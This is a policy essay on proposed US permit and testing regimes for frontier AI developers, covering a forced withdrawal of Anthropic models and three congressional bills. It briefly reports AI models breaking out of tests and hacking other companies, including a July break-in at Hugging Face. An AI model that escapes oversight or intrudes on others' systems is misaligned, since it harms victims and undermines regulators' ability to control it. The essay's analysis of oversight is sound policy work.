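The 1962 drug law specifies what companies have to prove, gives the FDA 180 days to decide, and lets a rejected company ask for a hearing. The kind of permit ARI describes has unspecified criteria that give an AI developer no such guidance, so it creates less information than an FDA permit does.

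The lesson other developers take from this case depends on how officials learned what worried them about Anthropic's models. If Anthropic told them, other developers will have noticed that it lost 19 days of sales on its best products for being candid. If officials found the problem in their own tests, the lesson is that silence wouldn't have helped. Outsiders can't tell which happened because the administration keeps its testing secret.

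Anthropic kept dealing with the government. It signed the White House accord in September and told the government about the visa forms in October. By December, it and OpenAI had told officials about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But those weaknesses were in other people's systems, so reporting them didn't expose either company to a penalty for a fault in its own model. A comparison of what Anthropic told government testers before and after June would be much better evidence, but nobody has published one.

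The withdrawal may have affected what Anthropic wanted from Congress. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably make it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and blames the company's business interests. After losing two models to unexplained criteria, Anthropic might also have had principled reasons to want the government's powers narrower, and the draft alone can't show which mattered more.

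OpenAI got gentler treatment. A request harms a company less than a forced withdrawal, and a limited release still lets some customers use the model, so a developer has more reason to keep officials informed. But when a government has shown that it can remove a competitor's products, a company may feel unable to refuse its requests. A company that receives only a request also has no formal order that a court could review. The public record doesn't show what OpenAI had to demonstrate before it could release GPT-5.6 more widely, or whether it shared more with officials afterwards.

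### Three bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None of them would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan released a revised version in November, but Obernolte hadn't formally joined it by early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, released the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy.

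| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government gets to know | Mainly what developers disclose and verifiers find | What it needs to decide on approval, with verifiers' findings | Its own test results, plus incident reports and safety plans |
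| What a developer needs before release | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Government approval | To meet government safety standards |
| What the government can forbid | Dangerous models | Any release without approval | Releases it finds unacceptably dangerous, too rapid growth in capabilities, and AI research with too little human oversight |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can generally release a model unless officials have grounds to stop it, so the developer may gain by not looking for evidence of danger. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer cannot release a model if that evidence is missing. It has to produce evidence, as drug companies do, but can still leave out unfavourable findings. The SAFE AI Act reduces this problem by having officials run the tests themselves.

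The SAFE AI Act's tests would also apply before a company uses a model in-house, where it could help build the next one. The draft's strongest provisions address this danger. They would let the government require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

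Such limits will be hard to write as fixed rules, because officials would have to measure how capable a model is. The computing power a company uses is easier to measure, but a company can also make faster progress by using the same computers more efficiently. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act deals with the same danger by adding a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

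Supporters of the SAFE AI Act argue that developers can't be trusted to regulate themselves. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. The bill would impose civil penalties and give the government emergency powers to respond to an immediate danger. Maloy stresses clear rules and outside checks, and wants Utah to be free to add its own safeguards.

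The FRONTIER Act's supporters make nearly the opposite argument about rules. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, says that writing "perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" because the technology changes too fast. He wants independent verifiers who compete for business and answer for what happens in the real world. This fits the case for principles, but the Gujarat audits show the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own inspectors. Competition would help only if verifiers won business by being accurate rather than lenient.

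The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews an earlier blueprint for a release permit. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers, because there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a permit will be weak if the agency behind it is weak.

Suppose the five developers each release six models a year, and a team of five specialists spends four weeks testing each one. That is 120 weeks of work for one team. If a team can test for 45 weeks a year, the government needs three teams, or 15 people. The American testing centre's present budget could just about pay for them, with little left for computing. If officials also had to test three in-house versions for every model released, they would need 11 teams. Without the extra teams, they would have to delay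 models, test them less thoroughly or approve some without testing them.

Industry's complaints have focused on confidentiality. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, from June, would have required developers to share data with licensed auditors and set a penalty of $1 million for each violation. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that the sharing requirement could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Theft from a regulator or auditor is a real danger, but developers also have a commercial interest in keeping auditors out.

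The bills also differ on how much they rely on lawsuits. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies. If OpenAI had to pay Hugging Face for every break-in like the one in July, it would have more reason to look for the problem beforehand, but less reason to tell a victim that hadn't noticed. The bill's incident reports would therefore matter more. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the hardest part to turn into a workable standard, but also the part that attaches consequences to breaching the other duties.

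The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness may be how late most of it would take effect. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, or in September 2028 if the president signed it in March 2027. The administration can make demands without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's task force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

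### Small companies and open models

Strict rules tend to cost small companies more in proportion to their size. A $5 million assessment would add half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion model, but 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million one. Large developers may even welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

The FRONTIER Act's backers tried to avoid this. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and set higher tiers for companies that had spent more on AI development over the previous three years. A statement from Rep. Obernolte's office says this would let smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with federal red tape.

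A fixed threshold can go out of date like any other rule. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>26</sup> in two years, and a new developer could then build an equally dangerous one without being covered by the law. If officials lower the threshold, the law will still cover the dangerous models, but it will also cover more small companies. Spending tiers have the same problem, since a dangerous model that was once very expensive to build may become cheap.

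Companies also care about following a single set of rules. The July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. The November revision sets only a federal minimum. This lets states go further when Congress has set the minimum too low, but a small company may have to follow several states' rules as well as the federal ones.

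Permits are hardest to apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The government was able to get Anthropic to withdraw two models because the company could shut off access to them. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order to the company could have removed the copies on other people's computers. Because officials can't recall an open model after approving it, they have good reason to demand more evidence first, and some small developers won't be able to provide it.

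Liability raises similar problems. A developer that sells access to its model can read the logs and stop a misbehaving agent, but one that has published the weights can't see what people do with them, and someone else may have removed the safeguards. Lawmakers would have to decide when responsibility passes to the person who changed the model. If it never did, few companies would risk publishing their weights.

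A permit system that discouraged open models would also leave independent researchers with fewer models to examine, although officials would learn more about the models that developers submitted for approval. Researchers can study an open model's weights without asking permission, and the teams that succeeded in Anthropic's auditing experiment all had access to the weights.
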